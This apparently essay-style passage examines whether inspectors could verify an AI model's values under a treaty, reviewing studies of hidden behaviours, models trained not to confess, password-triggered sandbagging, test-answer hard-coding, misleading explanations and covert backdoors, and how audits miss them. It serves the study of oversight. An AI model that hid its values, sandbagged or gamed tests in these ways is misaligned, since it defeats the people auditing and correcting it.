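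Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, put a version of the behavioral account to work. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They then fitted a formula to the choices:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *β_f d_f*

Here *p* is the probability that the model picks option A, *d_f* is A's lead over B on attribute *f*, and *β_f* is the weight the model appears to give that attribute. The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute that the models named as most important to them matched the one the formula identified only 61% of the time.

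Inspectors could do the same with port bids and include the bidder's country as an attribute. An even-handed model would give country a weight of zero. A model that picked the builder state's company in 60% of equal comparisons would give it a weight of about 0.4. On the behavioral account, the bias is just that weight. But the formula describes only the kinds of choices the inspectors tested, so it would miss a bias that appears only in response to a trigger they didn't test.

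The causal account could be more useful here, because inspectors who knew what produced the fair choices could predict what the model would do elsewhere. They would also have some idea of whether the behavior would survive further training, which might affect two models with the same answers differently.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Most current tools look for concepts, but Chalmers argues that concepts are not enough. A model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Inspectors therefore need to identify whole propositions and the model's attitude to each one, because expecting something is very different from having it as a goal.

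In the port example, the proposition might be that the builder state's company wins the contract. A model would break the norm if it represented this as a goal, but not if it represented it as a forecast or as a supposition it was working through for the user.

A model may also have a tendency without having a concept of it. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters the user, which they labeled "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even knowing what it is. Similarly, a model could favor a country without representing favoritism, and an inspector who searched for that concept would find nothing.

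Chalmers also separates attitudes that are active at a given moment from dispositional ones, which a person has even when asleep. In a neural network, the active ones would be in the activations and the dispositional ones in the weights. A value is dispositional, but probes, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders all read activations, so they can show a value only while some input makes it active.

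Many philosophical theories hold that what an internal state represents depends on the information it carries, how it is used, or both. A state carries information about cats if it tends to occur when cats are present. The model uses the state to represent cats if the state leads to behavior directed at cats. Researchers test for information with a probe, and for use by changing the state and watching the output.

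Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. They then altered the activations so that a black tile read as white, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is stronger evidence that the network used the board information than the probe results alone, since the probes might have picked up a correlation that the network never used.

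The researchers could train those probes because they knew where the tiles were. Inspectors don't know a model's goals in advance, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals without that knowledge. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would list a model's important attitudes as they change, and he expects the research to take decades. He uses "goal" in a sense that applies even to a thermostat, so inspectors could look for a model's goals without deciding whether it has a mind.

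### Conditions for a belief, applied to values

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating a model's internal state as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein focus on internals because a model's behavior seemed to them weak evidence of its beliefs, while researchers can read and change every number inside the model. Models now carry out long tasks on their own, which provides more behavioral evidence than was available then.

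Their conditions are:

- **Accuracy:** the beliefs that researchers decode are mostly true on subjects the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are logically consistent and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

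Each condition is a matter of degree, and none is enough on its own. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein reexamined probes that separated true from false statements with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth in the original examples. If inspectors trained a probe for favoritism only on port bids, it could fail in the same way on treaties.

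Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these conditions for beliefs. Coherence, uniformity and use carry over to values with little change, but accuracy does not, because a preference for one bidder is neither true nor false. The nearest substitute is to check whether the decoded value predicts the model's choices. This would make the inspection partly circular, because a probe trained to match the model's choices in the tests cannot detect a value that those choices conceal.

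### Evidence that preferences are stable

Under either account, inspectors have nothing to confirm if a model's preferences change with every question. The best-known evidence that preferences are more stable than that is in *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because some models always answer "A" when they have no preference.

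They then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by as much as the square root in the formula, the model picks the better one 84% of the time.

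Larger models fitted this description better. One test measured how often a model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

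Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from activations, and the probes were more accurate on larger models. The preferences of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed largely consistent across seven languages, different phrasings and different labels for the options.

"Utility Engineering" estimates that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model might deny this preference if asked directly. OpenAI is an American company, so inspectors can't assume that a model's bias will favor its developer's country.

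*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) also found stable priorities in three models' responses to everyday dilemmas from online forums. All three ranked kindness and connection to others last, below exploration and growth, both overall and within individual forums. Some other priorities varied, with the models putting more weight on security in advice aimed at women and on growth in advice about careers.

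### Evidence that preferences shift

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less order in models' answers. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, such as whether the answer options began or ended with "very important". On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

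Models' preferences were similarly unstable in a simulated hiring task, where they judged pairs of cover letters written to reflect opposite cultural values. The preferences changed when the prompt described the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager, and when the model had to give reasons before its rating.

Khan and colleagues also retested GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives by country. The model again favored some countries when it had to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair of countries. They concluded that the ranking may come from the test format and not from a fixed bias in the model.

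The neutral answer might instead be politeness learned in training. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models trained to appear neutral still revealed biased associations when they had to choose. If GPT-4o had no preference, its forced choices should also have split evenly once the testers averaged over both orders, but they did not. The forced choice matters more for the example norm, because a government that asks for a ranking of port bids needs a winner.

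*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study. It varied the task itself, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had checked that preferences persist when unrelated software logs come before the question. Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which is more democratic or has "better vibes". The models made these comparisons either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

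Comparing every pair of contexts for each model and trait gave 300 comparisons. The choices of country differed significantly in 37% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama model was the least. All five leaned more toward richer countries when the question came without a task than they did on average, so an inspector who asked only such questions would see the models near one end of their range.

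On matters of taste, models from France, China and the United States all leaned toward poorer countries, so the direction of the bias did not simply follow the developer's country either.

Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes. The broad order of the categories stayed the same when the task changed, but rankings within a category shifted. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. That would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one, which keeps the direction of the preference, but it could reverse a preference that started near one to one.

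This largely reconciles the two sets of results. Suppose the fraction inside Φ in the utility formula is 2 for one pair of outcomes, so the model picks the higher-utility one 98% of the time. If a new context lowers that number by 0.3, the model still picks it 96% of the time. For a pair that starts at 0.1, the same change takes the model from 54% to 42%, so it now picks the other outcome more often. Models' preferences seem to be stable when two outcomes differ greatly in utility, but not when they are close. Covert favoritism mostly affects close decisions, such as the choice between two good port bids, where the measurements are least stable.

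### Persona vectors

To test the causal account, inspectors need a way to find the internal state behind a tendency. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one of the simplest candidates. Each is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter.

*Persona Matters* (2026) sets out the procedure. Researchers write one set of instructions that encourages the trait and another that encourages its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both. A second AI model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that are coherent and clearly show what the instructions asked for. They then average the activations in each group and subtract:

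*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* with its opposite)

To measure the trait in a new answer, they take the answer's average activation *a* and compute *a* · *v*, as a probe does. A higher score suggests more of the trait. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector while it writes:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* pushes the model toward the trait and a negative one pushes it away. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers can monitor the score for signs that a model's character is changing and suppress unwanted traits that it picked up in fine-tuning. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies steering to decisions, including how much money a model shares with another player. Effects on decisions are closer to what inspectors need than changes in tone.

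Unlike an ordinary probe, the method needs only a description of the trait, not examples of real violations. The inspectors would compare the model's activations when they tell it to covertly favor one country's companies with its activations when they tell it to treat all companies alike.

But the resulting vector might represent obedience to an instruction to be biased, and a bias the model has without any instruction could look different inside. The model may also refuse to act biased. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails for some traits, but that researchers can recover the direction by using a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model. Inspectors could therefore fine-tune a copy to be openly biased and take the vector from that copy. Researchers don't yet know whether such a map of traits carries over to other models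 or remains accurate after fine-tuning.

Steering is also imprecise. *VSPO* (2026) notes that the effects of steering can depend heavily on how researchers build the vector, which layer they choose and how strongly they apply it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that one study of personality traits found directions that measured the traits well but were weaker at changing them, and that another found that the directions for different traits overlap. If the vectors for favoritism and self-confidence had equal length and were 60 degrees apart, steering along one would change the score on the other by half as much as it changed its own. A changed port ranking might then result from lower confidence.

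*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is more encouraging for inspectors who have a verified training record. It found that persona vectors remain informative across checkpoints and later stages of training, so these inspectors might be able to follow a trait as it develops. But the study covered only four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), all of which show in the text of an answer, unlike covert favoritism.

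### Representing a norm and acting on it

Suppose inspectors have a probe that reliably detects the concept of the builder state's national interest. The probe will probably fire whenever the model compares a bid from that state with a foreign one, because the concept is relevant to the request. Even a compliant model may need the concept to detect that a source is slanted, so the probe's reading alone can't distinguish a compliant model from a biased one.

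To find out what the concept does, the inspectors would have to remove it from the activations and see whether the model's choices change. The table shows four imaginary models that compare equally good bids. Their background material includes a report slanted toward the builder state.

| What the model does with the concept | Probe reading | Picks the builder state's company | After inspectors remove the concept |
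|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High | 50% | 50% |
| Favors the builder state | High | 60% | 50% |
| Discounts the slanted report | High | 50% | 60% |
| Favors the builder state, then corrects for it | High | 50% | 50% |

Losing the concept makes the model that favors the builder state fair, but it makes the model that was discounting the slanted report biased. A change in the output therefore doesn't prove a violation, and inspectors have to look at the direction of the change.

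The most troubling case is a model that corrects its own bias. Removing the concept disables both the bias and the correction, so the result looks the same as it would for a model that never used the concept. If a trigger disabled only the correction, the bias would appear. Inspectors could find this arrangement only by altering the later steps one at a time, which requires knowing where those steps are.

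As a control, the inspectors should also remove a random direction of the same size, to check that the choices don't change merely because the edit damaged the model. They could also replace the concept instead of deleting it, for example by inserting activations from a request that is identical except for the country. Even then, if the choices don't change, the reason might only be that the model stores the same information somewhere else.

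### What a positive confirmation would need

The parties would first have to agree on what even-handedness means. They might agree that swapping the bidders' countries must not change the ranking unless the user's criteria make the country relevant. They would also have to decide whether inspectors may force the model to choose or must let it answer "no preference", since GPT-4o passes one version of the test and fails the other. The treaty could define a violation by the model's behavior and use the internal cause as evidence of how the model would behave in untested situations.

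The inspectors would next need to find something inside the model that corresponds to the value. This may be impossible even in an honest model. A model could be fair simply because nothing in it favors any country. It would then have no internal state representing fairness, and the inspectors would again have to show that it contains no bias. They would have a better chance if the builder had trained the model to make an explicit check, such as whether it would rank the bids the same way with the names swapped. A treaty could require such a check partly to give inspectors something to look for.

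They would then have to show that this internal state causes the fair behavior. Weakening it should make the model less fair, and restoring it should bring the fairness back, with little effect on unrelated tasks. Mazeika and colleagues did not show this for the utilities their probes read. They did use fine-tuning to change a small model's preferences, raising its agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%, but this altered the weights in general and did not isolate the states the probes had found.

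Finally, the result would have to hold across contexts and languages. Five contexts, six languages and ten kinds of request make 300 combinations. With a significance threshold corrected for 300 tests, the inspectors would need about 530 questions per combination, or roughly 160,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference in any given combination. Asking that many questions is feasible, but they would also have to repeat the internal experiments in enough combinations to show that the same internal state is responsible. Even then, someone could have planted a trigger that none of the 300 combinations includes.

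## Whether internal access reveals more than questioning the model

Internal experiments on that scale need access to secret weights, so they are worthwhile only if they reveal something that questioning the model could not. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, calls black-box evaluation inadequate and unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. It states that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, but that both face significant challenges.

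An auditor who has a sparse autoencoder can usually chat with the model too, so a successful audit may be due to the chat rather than the autoencoder. Three groups have tried both internal access and chat on models with known flaws, and their results seem to conflict.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model flatters every user, for example, and another invents citations about AI safety. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

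Half of the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from made-up documents that described it. The models were also trained not to confess to the behavior, some more strongly than others. Each behavior therefore appears in four models, one for each combination of training method and strength, and some are much harder to audit than others.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the test model, and in most attempts it had one extra tool. At the end of each attempt it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

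| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with prompts from an AI helper | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with prompts from an AI helper | 53.2% |
| The model continues a reply that an AI helper began | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

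The three best tools are all black-box. They work without access to the model's weights, but they need more control over its input than a chat window offers. They performed best because an AI helper wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. The logit lens converts activations partway through the model into the words the model would predict if processing stopped there. With the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made little difference on models trained on demonstrations. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on those trained on demonstrations.

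The 6.7-point gain is less certain than the number of attempts suggests, because it comes from only 14 models, one per behavior. Going from never finding one behavior to always finding it would add seven points. One of the 14 models is skeptical of AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and succeeded eight times. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, but 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

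How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document models with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% on demonstration models with the stronger training. On those hardest models, the agent succeeded less often with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and none of the 12 raised its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

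The comparison also favored the black-box tools because the agent could give the AI helper a hint about what to explore, while the sparse autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens only returned readings from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. A bias about port contracts might not show up in those readings. An inspector would have the model rank two port bids and then read the activations behind that ranking, much as the agents with natural language autoencoders did with the chocolate recipes. AuditBench therefore shows that good prompting beats these particular white-box tools, but it doesn't show that questioning a model beats internal access in general.

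### Favoritism in the benchmark

One of the 14 behaviors is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is very close to what the example norm forbids. Sheshadri and colleagues used this behavior and five others to develop and tune their tools, so success on it would be weaker evidence than success on the eight they held back. Their discussion of the results doesn't single it out.

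In another case of favoritism, a model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. A tool that made the model write the user's messages worked in 15 of 16 attempts on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on demonstrations. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies, and the bias became obvious.

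Inspectors could test the port bids the same way, by having the model invent requests and counting which countries' companies appear in them. But the method worked because training had linked the behavior to a particular kind of user. It may not work on a bias the model absorbed from the internet, or on a very narrow one. When Lamerton and Roger studied hidden loyalty to one politician, even auditors who knew which politician the model favored, and under what conditions, had trouble detecting the loyalty because some models without it gave similar answers.

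### Why useful tools did not always help

Several tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use a tool at all, as in two-thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue raw text.

Some tools misled the agent. Steering a model toward honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.

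In other cases the agent had a good clue but did not use it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which pointed to the right subject, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence, such as mistaking a model's steadily growing enthusiasm for flattery.

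A stronger agent would probably make better use of this evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. People may already do better. In Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, a researcher with a sparse autoencoder needed only 90 minutes to find the objective. But treaty inspectors would still face the underlying difficulty, because they would have to see a feature labeled "shipping" and think to swap the countries' names on two port bids.

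AuditBench can't measure how often its tools would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find, because all 56 of its models had something to find. Its scoring also ignored up to nine wrong guesses. This matters for inspections between rival states, where an inspector would soon lose credibility if only one in ten accusations were correct.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game in which one team trained five models. Two of them sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not, but the team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had a combined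 160 hours to identify the sandbagging models.

These auditors could read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes, but they judged only one of the five models correctly. They would have been right about three if they had called every model innocent. The Alignment Forum post *auditing games for sandbagging paper* reports that they were over 90% confident that each innocent model was sandbagging. They gave one of the real sandbaggers only a 25% chance of sandbagging, and recommended it as the only model fit to deploy.

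Black-box methods failed because the other team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model closely. If the imitation is perfect, the answers are identical to an honest weaker model's, and no analysis of them can reveal the difference. The probes did better, correctly signaling deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but they also reacted to the innocent models' double negatives, and the auditors didn't know which signals to trust. In its summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the institute adds that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

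The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single worked example from a test was enough to restore its full performance on that test. However, the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging, and the auditors still judged only two of the five models correctly.

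A treaty could require extra training on fairly judged port bids, which might remove an undetected bias. But it might not remove the same bias from the model's treaty interpretations. In the game, training on one kind of test didn't reliably expose a model that underperformed only on another.

Ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues note that they planted the sandbagging directly, as a malicious developer might, and that a model which had to reason its way to sandbagging could be easier to catch.

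The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. AuditBench's behaviors show in the model's answers once someone asks the right question, while a sandbagging model's answers show only that something is missing. Covert favoritism is more like the AuditBench behaviors, since inspectors can swap the countries' names and see whether the ranking changes. They can't make such a comparison for a hidden ability, because they don't know how well the model could do.

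### Pando

Whether questioning a model is enough depends on how much its answers reveal. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Pando*. They fine-tuned a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, into 720 models that made yes-or-no decisions from ten listed facts, such as whether to buy a car given its color, brand and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, another third learned to give confident explanations based on facts the rule didn't use, and the rest had no training in explaining.

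An AI agent saw each model's decisions in ten cases and had to infer the rule behind them. A second AI then used the inferred rule to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. The table gives the percentage the second AI predicted correctly.

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
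| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Simply asking the models worked best when they were truthful. When they gave no explanation or a misleading one, the two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by about three to five points. The other white-box tools gave no reliable gain.

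Gradient methods measure how sensitive a decision is to each part of the input. Let *Δ* be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let *eₜ* be the list of numbers that represents the *t*-th piece of the input text. The simple method gives each fact the score

*s* = Σ ‖∂*Δ*/∂*eₜ*‖

where the sum covers the pieces of text that state the fact. A fact that the model ignores should score low. Relevance patching is a more elaborate method of the same family.

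These methods were better at showing which facts a model used than at predicting its decisions. Zhong and colleagues measured this with

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the facts named by the agent that really belonged to the rule, and *R* is the share of the rule's facts that the agent named. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. That is encouraging for inspectors of port bids, who mainly need to know whether the bidder's country affects the ranking. A high score for country would not tell them the direction of the effect, though.

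Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation in scores depended on which fact was being scored, and only 2% more on whether the rule used that fact. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly detected what the input was about, while relevance patching detected what the model's decision depended on. Inspectors would face the same problem with a probe for national interest.

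### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues proved that internal access can help only if it contains information that questioning hasn't already provided. Let *D* be the questions asked so far and the model's answers, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the output of a white-box tool, *X* a new case, and *Y* the model's decision in that case. Let Acc be the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets. Then

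0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *W* reduces the uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*.

To see why the bound holds, suppose that someone without the tool's output assigns probability *q* to a "yes" in the new case, and someone with it assigns probability *p*. Knowing *p* can improve the chance of a correct prediction by at most |*p* − *q*|. By Pinsker's inequality, |*p* − *q*| is at most the square root of half the divergence between the two predictions. That divergence averages *I* over all cases, which gives the bound.

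If the answers and the explanation already determine what the model will do, *I* is zero and no tool can help. Otherwise the bound rules out very little. It allows a gain of five points once *I* reaches 0.005, which is less than 1% of the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The bound also assumes an ideal predictor, whereas a real inspector may need a tool to notice a pattern that was already in the answers.

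In principle, internal access could add the most when a model has a trigger that nobody has tried, because its answers so far contain no information about what it does when the trigger appears. Pando doesn't test this. Its rules divide the cases fairly evenly, so every fact in a rule often affects the answer.

The tools' advantage also shrank as the agent saw more decisions. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about ten points when the models gave no explanation or a misleading one. Relevance patching would therefore be less useful to inspectors who can ask 20,000 questions about port bids than to those who must judge a model on a handful of long, expensive tasks. For rules that used four facts, every method in the table scored between 57% and 61%, while always giving the more common answer could be right up to 60% of the time.

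### Traces of narrow training

In all three experiments, researchers put the flaw into a finished model with a short course of training on a narrow subject. That may leave marks which make the flaw unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text before and after such training. At each of the first five positions in the text, they averaged the change in the activations:

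*δ* = mean(*h* after training − *h* before training)

The average indicated the subject of the training even though the passages were unrelated to it. The researchers also used *δ* to steer models while they answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been trained on false facts about baking wrote about how to bake a cake. An AI agent given these readings did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

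The agent identified a preference for cats in one of the 33 test models, which had learned it from lists of numbers. This suggests that inspectors with a verified training record could catch some of what they would miss by reading the training files, because they could compare the model with its earlier checkpoints. However, this was only one model, and its training was very narrow.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to whatever its training examples have in common. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared, though the model sometimes learned the intended behavior less well. Their finding may partly explain why white-box tools in AuditBench helped most on models trained on thousands of documents about a single behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws emerged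 more diffusely.

The training method can greatly affect how well inspection works, even between models that behave alike. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models, including a preference for Italian dishes. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the habit into the data from a late stage of the model's original training. Activation oracles did worst or second worst on the models trained this way.

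Szablewski and colleagues also passed each flawed model's habit to a model of a different origin by training the second model on the first one's answers. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of attempts on these student models, compared with 41.1% on models that had learned it directly. One possible reason is that artificial training texts have an unnatural style that leaves its own mark on a model, which the students didn't pick up because they learned from ordinary-looking answers.

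Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the test harder. In eight comparisons, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. The best results in the study generally came from comparing a model with an earlier version or a closely related one. A treaty could require the builder to supply earlier versions. But if a value formed gradually throughout training, there would be no version from just before it formed, and a comparison with a much earlier checkpoint would also pick up everything else the model had learned since.

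### Damaged test models

A badly built test model can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined some of the Pando models and found that the training had damaged them. The models kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method and ran the tools again. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage may explain part of its poor results in Pando.

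Across 19 of the *Model Organism Lottery* models, too, the logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order.

Wang and colleagues then planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as a tendency to choose a low dose when the patient is Asian. These biases are a good analogy for the port bids, because a fact about the person changes a decision it shouldn't affect. Across the 163 models they audited, a relative of the logit lens revealed more of the racial bias in models whose medical knowledge was better preserved, but less of a gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, and they give no simple rule for correcting a test result.

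White-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made the auditor worse at finding an age bias. Questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, but an inspecting state could not count on models doing this.

Test models can be made more realistic. One method that Wang and colleagues recommend is to average the flawed model's weights with those of the original:

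*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁

*W*₀ stands for the original weights and *W*₁ for the flawed ones. In one model, *q* = 0.8 left the planted bias as strong as before and repaired some of the damage. When *q* was below about 0.6, the bias became too weak to use.

Some models in an early version of AuditBench were also damaged, and went on to invent the user's reply after finishing an answer. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments.

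A planted behavior may also be too weak to test an auditor fairly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior in more than half of the situations meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been partly right. The paper's detection method, which further trains a limited part of the model, worked on all seven that passed.

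### From planted flaws to ordinary values

These distortions aren't known to cancel out. Narrow training leaves traces that make some tools look more effective than they are, damage to the model makes others perform worse, and the size of each effect varies with the behavior. So nobody can adjust AuditBench's 58.0%, or any other rate in these experiments, to get the chance of finding a bias in a real frontier model.

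Zhong and colleagues argue that failures are still informative, because a tool that can't recover a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to handle anything harder. This argument is reasonable for sparse autoencoders, which failed in several different experiments, but less convincing for the logit lens now that Wang and colleagues have linked some of its failures to damage.

Planted flaws are a fair stand-in for a bias that someone adds to a finished model with a few thousand examples, but a poor one for a value that forms throughout training from text that no one selected for the purpose. Such a value may have no distinctive style and may be connected to much else that the model knows. Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws to be harder to detect the earlier in training they enter, but they changed only one late stage of training.

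There is little evidence on flaws that nobody planted. Internal tools helped Anthropic trace Claude Opus 4.6's stray answers in Russian to faulty training examples. But anyone could see that the model was using the wrong language, so the case shows that internal tools can help explain such a flaw, not that they can discover one.

Researchers could test whether auditors can discover biases that ordinary training has already left in models, such as the lean toward richer countries, which Trhlik and colleagues found was stronger in questions without a task. Auditors unaware of this finding could examine the models, some using internals and others using only questions, and researchers could check their results against the published measurements. A tool that found the lean would have passed a test much closer to the one needed to verify a treaty.

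## Whether a clean result can be trusted when the inspected state built the model

A tool that found the lean toward richer countries might still miss a bias that a builder had concealed, because nobody tried to hide that lean. A state under inspection trains the model, keeps the weights and can practice evading every inspection method it knows. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative plans for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that breaks the rules whenever it expects not to be caught. How far a clean result can be trusted depends on how often the inspection would have caught a state that was hiding a bias.

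### The burden of proof for negative claims

A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but it has no comparably simple way to prove that it has none, since a weapon could be wherever inspectors haven't looked. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. Under the example norm, a modest set of transcripts could establish a violation if the builder state's port bid wins, then loses when inspectors swap the countries' names, but no number of fair rankings would show that the model is unbiased.

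Arms inspectors guard against concealment partly by having the state declare its sites, equipment and staff, which gives them a limited number of concrete claims to check. They also search for anything the state left out, and the risk of exposure discourages omissions. Finally, they can account for an input that exists in a known quantity. If a state has 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can match 95% of the chips' computing time to declared work, at most 5% is left for undeclared work, unless the state also has secret chips.

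Inspectors can check the files around a model, such as its training data, by having the state declare them and then searching for omissions. They can't find a bias through accounting, because a bias doesn't use up anything they can measure. The same weights that rank bids fairly on most days can rank them unfairly when a trigger appears, so explaining what a weight usually does doesn't rule out a second role.

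### What a clean audit is worth

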